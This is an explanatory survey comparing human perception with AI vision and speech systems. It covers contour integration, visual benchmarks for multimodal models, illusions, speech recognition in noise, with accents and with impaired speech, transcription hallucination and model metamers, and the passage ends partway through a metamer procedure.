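People can also recognise an object when most of its outline is missing. They join the remaining fragments into a continuous shape, which is called contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They turned pictures of objects such as hats, bananas and sewing machines into outlines, then replaced each outline with separate marks. The fullest versions had as many marks as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had only 12% of that number. Half the participants saw short lines that followed the outline's direction, and the other half saw spots with no direction. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people chose from 12 answers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

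The researchers tested the networks in two ways. If a network already had suitable labels, they matched those labels to the 12 categories. They also trained a new final stage for each network, using 120 fragmented pictures of other examples of the same objects. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Share of marks remaining | People | Networks as trained | Networks with a new final stage |
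|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 82% | 15% | 44% |

With very few marks, the refitted networks did about as well as people. But people improved much faster as marks were added.

The networks behind these averages differed widely in accuracy. The number of pictures a network had trained on was the best predictor of its accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), while its design mattered much less. Over all conditions, including the intact pictures, the best refitted network averaged 55%, close to people's 59%. No network exceeded 36% without the new final stage. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested separately, came close to human accuracy with no extra training.

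*Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a later conference abstract from the same group (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), reports that all the networks were "far below human levels" on the fragments. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o was not one of the 1,038 networks, but the wording is hard to reconcile with the results for the best refitted networks. The abstract also reports that contour integration seemed independent of how well a network recognises objects in general, whereas the 2025 paper found a correlation of 0.67 between the two in a subset of 50 networks.

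Lonnqvist and colleagues measured contour integration by subtracting each network's accuracy on the spots from its accuracy on the lines. A network that scored 60% on lines and 50% on spots would have an integration bias of 10 points. People did better with lines, since the direction of each line helps to show where the outline goes next. The networks did too, though usually by less, and those trained on more pictures tended to gain more. Networks trained on more data also tend to be better at many other things, so this correlation can't prove that joining contours makes a network good at recognising objects.

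The researchers got more direct evidence by training small networks on ordinary photographs and fragmented versions of them. These networks scored higher on shape bias than the network Geirhos and colleagues had trained on restyled pictures, although they became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. The network trained on restyled pictures had a raised shape bias but barely half of people's integration bias. A network can therefore do well on the conflict test and still be poor at joining up an outline.

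*AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* (John, 2025) describes a Harvard study in which networks that pass information in only one direction, without the feedback connections found in the brain, learned to link fragments into outlines. They worked best after training on gently curved contours, which people also detect most easily. These results weaken the view that the design of one-way networks rules out human-like shape perception, and suggest that the choice of training pictures matters a great deal.

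### A more direct test of global shape, and the models tested so far

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that researchers should stop forcing a choice between shape and texture, because a good vision system would use both. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same pieces, arranged differently to show different objects. A model has to use the arrangement to name both objects correctly. Unlike the shape-bias score, this test doesn't penalise a model for also being good at textures.

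We can learn less from these experiments about current multimodal models than about the networks that came before them. Cutler and colleagues tested no multimodal models. Some of the models tested by He's team were trained on pictures and text, but it's unclear from the news reports whether any of them was a chat model. The EPFL team tested one, GPT-4o, and it was the only model that came close to human performance on the fragments without extra training. Its success shows that not all machine vision fails this test, but results from one model on 12 kinds of object can't show how newer systems would handle silhouettes, scrambled outlines or a cat made of crosses.

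## Testing everyday seeing in current multimodal models

The shape experiments mostly tested networks that can only choose a label. A multimodal model accepts questions in words, so researchers can test it on everyday visual tasks, such as counting the eggs in a tray, following one cable through a tangle, comparing two keys or reading a sign in a cluttered street. People find these tasks easy but rarely do them in a single glance. Someone counting thirty coins looks at a few at a time, keeps a running total and goes back if they lose their place. Vision researchers call this active observation, because each look depends on what the last one revealed.

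A multimodal model can return to the patch vectors for every word it writes, so it could in principle work through a picture step by step too. Researchers can't tell from its design whether it does, and have to find out from its answers.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Exam for Active Observers* with ActiveVision, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 85 pictures covering 17 tasks. They designed the pictures so that no short description would contain the answer. For example, "several loops of rope, tangled together" is a fair summary of one picture but doesn't give the number of loops. A program first drew random shapes and curves, so the researchers knew the exact answers. An image generator then turned each drawing into a realistic scene, with tangled curves becoming ropes on driftwood and chains of arrows becoming stones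 linked by footprints.

The tasks fall into three families. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, scored highest of the six models in the main comparison.

| Task family | Example | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed scanning | Count the separate loops in a tangle | 12% | 95% |
| Sequential traversal | List the labels along a winding curve | 4% | 100% |
| Visual attribute transfer | Count the shapes that match a template | 14% | 94% |
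| All 85 pictures | | 10.6% | 96.1% |

The human figures come from three participants, who needed about 34 seconds per picture. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved three of the 85 pictures. The test has too few pictures to rank the models reliably, since GPT-5.5's nine correct answers are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%. But the gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance.

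Zhang and colleagues accepted only exact answers, which could make a model look worse than it is. A model that gets each step of a path right 90% of the time would complete a six-step path only 53% of the time ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). But on the three tasks that require listing things along a path in order, no model completed a single path, and the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. In the counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects grew.

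When asked to find differences between two panels, the models mostly answered that there were none. When GPT-5.5 answered immediately, it found about a quarter of the differences and reported some that weren't there. At its three highest levels of reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before answering), it reported no differences.

Over the whole test, going from no reasoning to the most reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made it nearly a hundred times as expensive per picture. Without reasoning, it did no better than the 2.4% it scored when the researchers left out the pictures.

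Zhang and colleagues also let three AI agents write and run their own image-analysis code, which raised the scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. Code helped most with comparisons, where a program can cut out a template and measure it against each candidate. It helped much less with paths. The best agent solved 10 of the 25 path pictures, the other two solved one and three, and all three failed on every tangle of loops. In one hedge maze, an agent's code treated a shadowed hedge as an open corridor and drew a route through it. The agent accepted the route, although a person looking at the drawing would have spotted the mistake. Code can replace some of the looking, but someone or something still has to check its output against the picture.

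ActiveVision uses synthetic pictures and tasks that the researchers chose because they expected them to require more than a single look, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Its results date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. There seem to be no published ActiveVision scores for that model or other later ones, so the gap may have changed.

### What a score of 65.6% means

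Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, did test GPT-6 Astra. Their benchmark has 2,876 short-answer questions about single pictures, and each question had to pass five checks:

1. The question is clear, for example about whether partly hidden objects count.
2. It has only one correct answer.
3. The picture alone supports that answer.
4. Three adults, working separately, all give the correct answer. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in, but may not edit the picture.
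5. The wording doesn't give the answer away to someone who hasn't seen the picture.

GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, the highest of eight models. It scored 84.0% on tracing lines but only 53.9% on recognising written characters and 27.5% on counting. No other model scored higher on counting. The line-tracing test had only 25 questions, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.0% on the same questions, so tracing may have improved considerably since the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

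Some of the errors look like guesses based on context. One picture showed the letters "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries.

After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered, so GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't mean that it fails on a third of the things people see easily. Suppose 10,000 questions pass the checks and models have mastered 8,000 of them. A model that solves those 8,000 and 65.6% of the other 2,000 would have a published score of 65.6%, but it could answer about 93% of the original 10,000. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used to select them, so readers can't adjust the scores for the removal. They warn that the scores are not estimates of everyday error rates.

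The selection makes the model look worse, but the scoring makes it look better. Su and colleagues gave each model three tries and counted a question as solved if at least one was right, a measure called pass@3. Someone who asks a question once needs to know the single-try rate $p$, which pass@3 doesn't determine. If the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, extra tries don't help, and $p$ is 65.6%. If every question is equally hard and the tries are independent, then

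$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.656, \qquad p = 1-\sqrt[3]{0.344} \approx 0.30.$$

If the tries on each question are independent, a mixture of easy and hard questions gives a rate between 30% and 65.6%. The rate could be as low as 21.9% (a third of 65.6%) only if the model got each solved question right exactly once, which is very unlikely with independent tries.

In the published examples, "Grito" came up every time, but when GPT-6 Astra had to count the matching rings in a picture with 106 of them, it answered 56, 78 and 121. The human standard was also stricter, since all three reviewers had to be right. If Su and colleagues had required the model to be right on all three tries, its score would have stayed at 65.6% with tries that always agreed, but dropped to about 3% ($0.30^3$) with independent tries and equally hard questions.

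The counting result is weak even with three tries, with 36 of 131 questions answered correctly. However, some of these questions are hard to call effortless for people. A reviewer with 60 seconds to count 106 rings must count each one in just over half a second, unless the layout offers a shortcut.

### Where the models match or beat people

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture of GPT-6 Astra in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. They tested Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 existing benchmarks. The table compares some of their results for Astra with those of Su and colleagues.

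| Ability | GPT-6 Astra (Rasheed and colleagues) | People (Rasheed and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, pass@3 (Su and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1% | 98.0% | 58.0% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% | 27.5% |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1% | 96.5% | 83.4% |

The same model reads text as well as people do on one set of questions but fails two-fifths of another set, chosen by different people. The second set leaves out questions that models had already mastered, which probably explains much of the difference, although the sets also differ in other ways. A buyer who wants a system to read delivery labels would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of their own labels than from either score.

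GPT-6 Astra also matched people on spatial reasoning about flat pictures (96.0% against 95.8%) and beat them on documents and charts (92.8% against 89.3%). It was well behind on general visual recognition (77.0% against 98.9%) and further behind on microscope and pathology images (23.8% against 82.0%). Rasheed and colleagues took the human figures from the original benchmarks and didn't test people themselves, so differences of a fraction of a point aren't meaningful. They also found that the model counted better with tools, which it used to mark each object before counting the marks.

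In an October 2026 test of 3D reasoning, models beat people on some tasks and failed almost completely on another, though these tasks all used the same kind of object. The test showed virtual objects, each made of 10 to 15 blocks, from two opposite sides. Thirty volunteers answered one question for each of 13 tasks. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-6 Astra, answered at least 100 questions per task.

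The best models beat the volunteers at judging whether an object would fit in a container and whether it had a column taller than a given height. But the volunteers correctly counted the blocks of each colour 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best model. Across all the tasks, the volunteers averaged 70.0% and the best model 51.5%.

The best model was right about the tall column 90.0% of the time, but a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 77.0% without looking at any images. The colour question allows no such shortcut, and its scoring counts an answer as correct only if the count for every colour is right. This strict scoring can't explain the whole gap, though, because most of the models' individual counts were less accurate than guessing each colour's average.

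### Optical illusions

People misperceive optical illusions, so a model that perceived as they do would make the same mistakes, and some networks do. Maechler (2025) cites earlier work in which certain image networks showed the tilt illusion, where surrounding lines make another line look more tilted than it is. Nautilus reports that networks are also subject to the illusion of Benham's Top, a spinning black-and-white disc on which people see colours. Some networks that estimate motion reproduce the reverse-phi illusion, in which a pattern that swaps light and dark as it moves seems to travel backwards.

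Other illusions have little effect on machines. In the still picture Rotating Snakes, people see coloured rings turn, but most of the motion-estimating networks researchers tested detected no rotation. When the researchers simulated the eye's quick jumps, only a network modelled on human motion processing detected rotation.

Computer-vision systems also don't show the motion aftereffect, the Russian journalist Губайловский reports in *Оптическая иллюзия выявила «слепое пятно» в системе компьютерного зрения*. After watching a waterfall, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards, and recordings from the brains of macaques show a similar shift. A network that processes every image separately can't show this effect, because it depends on what the viewer saw before.

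Chatbots are harder to test because their training text discusses famous illusions. Scientific American reports that some illusions fool them and that they occasionally answer with nonsense. A chatbot that calls two lines equal despite their arrowheads may have compared them, or it may have recognised the picture and repeated the textbook answer. An experimenter can find out which by drawing one line clearly longer than the other. If the chatbot still calls them equal and explains the illusion, it would be making the same kind of error as "Grito", giving a familiar answer instead of reporting what is in the picture.

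### Telling a failure of seeing from a failure of knowledge or reasoning

A model that gives the wrong native region for a moth in a photograph may have failed to recognise the moth, or it may not know where that moth lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these causes with a series of checks on four fairly small open models:

1. They replaced the picture with a blank one. If any model still answered correctly, they discarded the question, since it didn't require sight.
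2. They asked the model whether the picture showed the correct species, then asked the same about three wrong ones. Only a "yes" followed by three "no"s counted as recognition, which a model answering at random would achieve once in 16 attempts.
3. If the model recognised the species but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the species named. A correct answer now meant that the model had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. Another wrong answer meant that it probably lacked the fact.

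The researchers also took pictures that a model had recognised, then blurred and degraded them until it no longer could. This gave them examples of failures caused by the image itself.

On the questions about plants and animals, missing facts accounted for 51% to 64% of all cases, depending on the model. Failure to recognise the species accounted for 6% to 26%, and failure to retrieve a known fact for 13% to 21%. A better camera would not have helped much with most of these errors. The line between recognition and retrieval is less certain, because a model might rule out three random insects without identifying the exact moth species. Naming the species would then supply what the model had failed to see, and Vo and colleagues would wrongly count the error as a retrieval failure.

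To separate seeing from reasoning, an experimenter can give the model the visual facts as text. In the 3D test, researchers did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model they had trained to count the blocks of each colour. When it had to say from the pictures which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time. When it was given its own earlier counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time, rising to 99.4% when those counts were all correct. So it could do the reasoning but didn't reliably get the information it needed from the pictures.

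That still leaves two possible causes. The image encoder may not have captured the information, or the language model may not have used it. To find out, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, on the vectors that the language model receives from the encoder. The probe got every colour count right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B before its extra training. The probe may have learned to do some of the counting itself, so this result doesn't prove that the vectors already contained the counts. But the extra training, which changed only the language model and not the encoder, raised Qwen's own score to 68.6%.

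## Testing speech recognition against human listeners

Researchers usually compare speech recognisers with people by having volunteers type out the same recordings, then checking both sets of transcripts against what the speaker said. As with the picture tests, the results depend heavily on the conditions. For example, some current recognisers do better than people in steady noise but much worse on damaged radio speech.

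### Scoring a transcript

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the correct text and counts the substituted words ($S$), the deleted words ($D$) and the inserted words ($I$). With $N$ words actually spoken,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose a doctor dictates "do not resume the tablets" and the recogniser outputs "do resume the tablets". It has dropped one of five words, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%, and the instruction now means the opposite. If the recogniser had output "do not resume these tablets", the WER would also be 20%, but the error would probably harm nobody. The WER can exceed 100%, because words the recogniser inserts also count as errors.

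Small differences between published scores may come from the scoring rules. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that counting punctuation lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for two recognisers that don't output punctuation.

Transcripts can also understate what people perceive. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) played people synthetic commands that recognisers accept as speech but that listeners reportedly hear as meaningless noise. People who couldn't transcribe the commands could still tell them from closely matched non-speech, and could finish common phrases and solve simple sums played in the same kind of audio.

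### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which American strangers discuss a set topic. The system and professional transcribers both had a word error rate (WER) of 5.9%. In March 2017, IBM researchers put the human figure at 5.1% and their own system at 5.5%. Microsoft reported 5.1% for its system that August.

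The human target had moved by almost a point in five months only because researchers had measured different transcribers. The claims also covered only telephone conversations in which each caller spoke into their own phone, and the systems had trained on many hours of similar calls. Parity on Switchboard therefore gave little indication of how well the systems would work with a noisy room, a distant microphone, several voices at once, an unfamiliar accent or a speech impairment.

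### Noise, and software that removes it

The signal-to-noise ratio gives the power of the speech relative to the background, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times as much power as the noise, and at −2.5 dB it has about 56% as much.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with two recognisers, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. The recordings contained either steady noise with the frequency balance of speech or pub noise, at several signal-to-noise ratios, and some of the speakers wore face masks. People beat every system except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in all conditions except pub noise. In pub noise, the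 two performed equally well, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. Each word was hard to predict from the words before it, so guessing from context probably doesn't explain Whisper's lead. Pub noise rises and falls, so people may have matched Whisper there by catching words in the quieter moments.

De Oliveira and colleagues also tested speech after software had removed the noise, which many phone users hear without knowing it. Twenty people transcribed recordings averaging 11 seconds, with signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB, and could pause and replay them. The table gives the percentage of words right (100% minus the WER) for people and four of the seven recognisers. The last two columns show results for the most and least successful of five noise-removal programs.

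| | Clean | Noisy | Best noise removal | Worst noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 64.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

In noise, Parakeet, a recogniser trained on about 120,000 hours of English speech, made about a third as many errors as people did. Noise-removal programs also damaged the speech, and every one of them made people less accurate, but the best one raised wav2vec 2.0's accuracy by 11 points. An engineer who used that recogniser to judge a noise filter could conclude that the filter helps when it makes speech harder for people to follow. Automatic measures of sound quality can mislead too, since the program with the worst results for people scored highest on one of them.

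Whisper Base did slightly worse than people in noise, and fell further behind after two of the noise-removal programs, although De Oliveira and colleagues write that Whisper and Parakeet beat people in all settings. The human scores may also be somewhat lower than native speakers would get, because the paper says only that the listeners came from "diverse backgrounds".

### Competing voices and echoing rooms

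When several people talk at once, a listener can follow one of them by the direction, pitch and subject of the speech. *Auditory System for a Mobile Robot* (2016) describes a small test in which five listeners wrote down the digits that one speaker read out while two others read digits of their own. The robot's system did at least as well as the listeners. One digit gives no clue to the next, so the listeners lost one of people's main advantages. The author didn't expect the result to hold for real conversation, where people are good at guessing the next word.

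In *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) report that people far outperformed models on an "auditory Turing test". Its clips include overlapping voices, heavy noise and distorted phone speech. Nine volunteers solved 52% of their clips on average, with individual scores from 30% to 83%. The best model, the audio version of GPT-4o, solved 6.9%.

These figures are weak evidence. The volunteers tried 23 clips and the models 131, so one group may have had harder clips. The paper reports 917 challenges, but this appears to be the same 131 clips counted once for each of seven models. Two of the models got nothing right, and the paper lists 262 tests "with errors", which is exactly the number of clips given to two models, so those two may never have run properly. Noever and McKee also call human performance "near-perfect" in one passage and give it as 52% in another. Their most useful observation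 is that a model transcribed overlapping speech much better after another program had separated the voices, but they don't say how much better.

There is even less evidence on reverberation, the echo that smears each sound into the next in a hall or stairwell. Noever and McKee write that people could make out echoing phrases and that machine transcription failed almost entirely. But they give no separate score for echo, and the models' best score, 25%, was in the spatial category, which seems to have included the echoing clips. Someone choosing a recogniser for an echoing room would have to test it there.

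### Speech that is reversed, chopped up or sped up

Researchers can also distort speech in ways that people tolerate to a known degree, then check whether machines tolerate the distortions equally well. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) did this with several types of recogniser in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*. They compared the machines' results with curves from earlier experiments on people rather than testing new listeners.

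One distortion cuts a recording into short slices and plays each slice backwards. People understand such speech perfectly when the slices last 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly when they last more than 100. The recognisers' accuracy fell off at similar lengths, although nobody had trained them on reversed speech. The recognisers also performed similarly to people on speech that was stretched, compressed or coarsened in the way pixelation coarsens an image. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these similarities don't prove the machines process speech as people do. If speech carries its information at certain timescales, any system that uses the information will fail when a distortion destroys it.

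The recognisers differed more from people, and from one another, when noise or silence replaced half of the recording. The clearest difference came from repackaging, in which the researchers sped up the speech, cut it into pieces and inserted silence between them. People find speech at about three times its normal speed very hard to follow, but they understand much more of it once the silences restore its original length. Every recogniser instead made more errors as the silences got longer, whatever settings the researchers tried.

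Several theories explain people's recovery by how the brain handles time, for example through rhythms of neural activity that depend on speech arriving at a certain pace. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that recognisers would need a new design rather than just more training. They didn't retrain the networks to test this, and the networks were older than Whisper.

Many people play recordings at 1.5 times normal speed, whereas few will ever hear repackaged speech. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested speech recognisers at this speed on discussions of research papers. For an Australian speaker's recordings, the WER rose from 5% to 26% for CrisperWhisper, from 9% to 21% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 18% to 26% for OpenAI's Whisper service. Earlier experiments suggest that people can still follow speech at considerably higher speeds, but Jin and colleagues did not test any listeners.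 They also made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, which may have favoured that model.

### Damaged radio signals

A weak digital radio signal corrupts some of the bits that encode the voice. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with 29 online volunteers. Each volunteer listened once to each of 60 recordings in which a synthetic voice spelled out a number plate in the radio alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo" and so on). The researchers varied the encoding and the length of the error bursts, then ran the same recordings through Google's recogniser and two sizes of Whisper.

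People were significantly more accurate in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their advantage was largest with long bursts. The paper's statistics don't support its conclusion that Whisper did better than people on short bursts with one of the encodings. Whisper's lead there was not significant ($p \approx 0.27$), and a figure caption gives the probability of a burst in that condition as zero. So Whisper may, at most, match people on an undamaged signal.

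These results and the noise results differ on whether humans or machines do better, and the test material may be part of the reason. A random number plate has no grammar or topic to help a recogniser work out a damaged word. Corrupted bits also produce chirps and dropouts that are probably much rarer in training recordings than ordinary background noise.

### Accents

*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) compared four recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios. A supervisor therefore can't predict Whisper's mistakes by noticing which words are hard to make out.

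Tests without human listeners suggest that an accent alone is now a moderate problem for the best systems. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four recognisers on eight public collections of speech and found average word error rates of 6% to 11% for accented speech and 19% to 31% for noisy speech. Errors increased when several difficulties occurred together.

Vocabulary may matter as much as pronunciation. In the recordings made by Jin and colleagues, the smallest version of Whisper got 35 of 117 technical words wrong, but only 62 of 966 grammatical words such as "a" and "will". Further training on these recordings cut the medium version's word error rate from 13.5% to 4.5%. But there was only one speaker per accent, so the training and test recordings came from the same people, and the model may have adapted to their voices and favourite terms more than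 to their accents.

### Impaired speech

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech teenager. A spinal injury left the teenager with severe dysarthria (weak control of the muscles used in speech) and an opening in the windpipe for breathing. Listeners and the recogniser transcribed 25 recordings of one to three words each. The researchers scored the transcripts by character error rate, which applies the WER formula to letters instead of words.

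| | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Eight listeners who didn't know the speaker | 1.18 |
| Four of the speaker's assistants, average | 0.71 |
| Personal recogniser | 0.57 |
| Best of the four assistants | 0.42 |

A rate above 1 means that the unfamiliar listeners made more errors than there were letters in the correct transcript. The machine made far fewer errors, but it had trained on about 27 hours of this teenager's speech, while the listeners had never heard the teenager speak. Without such training, Whisper large-v3 didn't get a single word right.

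The assistants are a better comparison, and the recogniser beat three of the four. The one who did better had helped prepare the recordings, so they knew the kind of thing the speaker was likely to say and had practice understanding the voice from sound alone. The other assistants normally watch the speaker's lips and can ask again, but could do neither in the test. The system's error rate was higher in spontaneous conversation, at 0.64, but the speaker still found it useful. They reported that it understood them most of the time, except for the names of rockets and space shuttles, which most people get wrong too.

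General-purpose recognisers can fail badly on impaired speech. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested four systems on recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate and found word error rates between 170% and 668%. Many of the recordings contained only a syllable or a short word, and the recognisers often added words the children had not said. Sometimes they identified the wrong language and produced random characters, most often in Arabic or Korean.

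### Why recognisers invent fluent text

People can leave a gap when they miss a word, and the listeners in Patman and Chodroff's experiment often wrote fragments of sentences. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences and fill the gaps with entirely wrong information.

These differences follow from how the two programs turn sound into text. The version of wav2vec 2.0 used for transcription chooses letters for each short stretch of sound without taking into account the letters it chooses elsewhere, so unclear sound leads to odd spelling. Whisper's decoder chooses each piece of text $w_t$ using both the audio $a$ and the text so far:

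$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, a).$$

Suppose the decoder has written "do not resume the", and the next sound fits "tablets" and "tallest" equally well. "Tablets" is much more likely to come next, so the decoder picks it and will usually be right. Now suppose a slamming door covers the word completely. The audio no longer favours any word, so the earlier text largely determines the probabilities. If "tablets" has a probability of 0.2 and every other word has less, a decoder that always picks the most likely word still writes "tablets".

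Whisper could in principle output something like "[inaudible]", but training gives it little reason to. Its training transcripts mostly contain the words people said, and seldom a note that someone couldn't make them out. An invented word also becomes part of the text that the decoder uses to choose the next one, so a single wrong guess can grow into a sentence or a loop. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most when the noise was strong. Repeated phrases pushed one score to a WER of 2,161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. (For their averages, the researchers counted any transcript with a WER over 100% as 0% accurate, so that a few such cases wouldn't dominate.)

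Slips of the tongue show the influence of context even in clear recordings. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran WhisperX, a transcription program that uses Whisper, on podcasts containing 5,300 slips. When a speaker mispronounced a word, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time and the mispronunciation 2% of the time. When the speaker said a different word, such as "username" for "password", it wrote the intended word 43% of the time. That share was 43 percentage points higher when the speaker broke off partway through the wrong word than when they finished it. Context seems to have counted for more when there was less sound to support the wrong word.

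These percentages are approximate, because the script that sorted the transcripts was about 85% accurate in a spot check. Alderete and colleagues also didn't test human listeners, who often miss slips too. Many readers would prefer a transcript with the slips corrected, but a court record needs the words the speaker actually said. The same process can also produce a plausible word that the speaker neither said nor meant, and readers can't spot such an error without checking the recording, as they could a gap or gibberish.

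Engineers can add something like "I didn't catch that" by making the software discard text when the model's probabilities are low. Nadrchal and colleagues' recogniser drops any transcription whose pieces have an average probability below 0.712. A higher threshold would remove more invented text but also more correct words, and it would still miss invented text with a high probability.

### Tone of voice

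Even a perfect transcript leaves out most of how the speaker said the words. "You took the tablets" can be a statement, a question or an accusation, and at best a transcript adds a question mark.

*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machines detect pitch errors. In Japanese, the pattern of high and low pitch can change a word's meaning. In standard Japanese, for example, *hashi* means "chopsticks" when the pitch falls and "bridge" when it rises. The researchers generated sentences with a synthetic voice and swapped high and low pitch in some of the phrases. Fifteen native speakers rated how natural each sentence sounded, from 1 to 5. Their average rating fell from 4.00 with no swaps to 3.19 with pitch swapped in 10–20% of phrases, and to 2.16 with 80–90%.

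The scores from six programs that predict such ratings changed by no more than 0.1. Most of the programs had ranked noisy, clipped and compressed recordings in much the same order as people did, so they could detect damage to the sound. Five of the six also tended to give higher scores to speakers with deeper voices, while people's ratings were almost unrelated to pitch.

These programs score speech rather than transcribe it, and none had been trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of the failure. But four of them use wav2vec 2.0 or a similar general-purpose speech encoder. If a recogniser or voice assistant uses the same kind of encoder, its designers can't assume that it will respond to intonation.

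A multimodal model that takes speech directly doesn't need a transcript, so its encoder can pass on pitch, loudness and timing along with the words. The model could use these cues to detect stress or emotion, or to tell one speaker from another. But if its speech training consists mainly of recordings paired with transcripts, it gets little reward for doing so. Takagi and colleagues' experiment and GPT-4o's poor score on the auditory Turing test don't establish whether such models use these cues, since the experiment tested only rating programs and the Turing test required only transcription.

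An experimenter could record "I didn't take your tablets" twice, once stressing "I" and once stressing "your", and ask the model what the speaker is implying. The first suggests someone else took them, and the second suggests the speaker took someone else's. If the model gives the same answer to both, it is probably relying on the words alone. Recording a neutral sentence in a calm voice and a frightened one would similarly test whether the model detects emotion, and recording it in two people's voices would test whether it distinguishes speakers.

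Many transcription systems use separate software to work out who is speaking. WhisperX, for example, adds one program to detect speech and another to tell speakers apart. Nadrchal and colleagues also used separate programs for these two jobs in spontaneous conversation, but their speech detector sometimes reacted to the voice of the person talking with the teenager. When they marked the start and end of the teenager's speech by hand, the character error rate fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

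## Making images and sounds on which people and models disagree

In the tests described so far, an experimenter decided how to change a picture or recording, for example by blurring it or playing slices of it backwards. Such tests find only the differences that somebody thought to look for. Researchers can also use models to build the input, then ask people what they see or hear. They mainly build two kinds of input. One is a model metamer, an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a natural one. The other is a controversial stimulus, an input that two models confidently label differently.

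### From colour matching to a two-pixel model

The idea of a metamer comes from the study of colour. A lamp that emits only yellow light can look exactly like a patch of screen that mixes red and green. Two physically different lights look the same if they affect each of the eye's three types of colour sensor by the same amount. Scientists used such matches to infer that there are three types, as Kamao, Ono and colleagues recount in *MAME* (2026).

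A model can have metamers too. Suppose a model takes in two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 9, and keeps only their sum. The images (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, so they are the same to this model, though a person would see two greys in one and a bright pixel beside a black one in the other. No later stage can tell them apart, because it receives only the sum. If the next stage keeps only whether the sum is above 6, (9, 9) also becomes a metamer of the other two. In a network that passes information in one direction, the set of metamers can grow from stage to stage but can't shrink.

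A recogniser has to treat different speakers' versions of a word alike, so having metamers is not in itself a fault. Researchers want to know whether the recogniser ignores the same differences that people do.

### Making a metamer step by step

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this procedure:

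1. Put a natural image or sound through the model and record the activations $A$, the numbers that one chosen stage produces.
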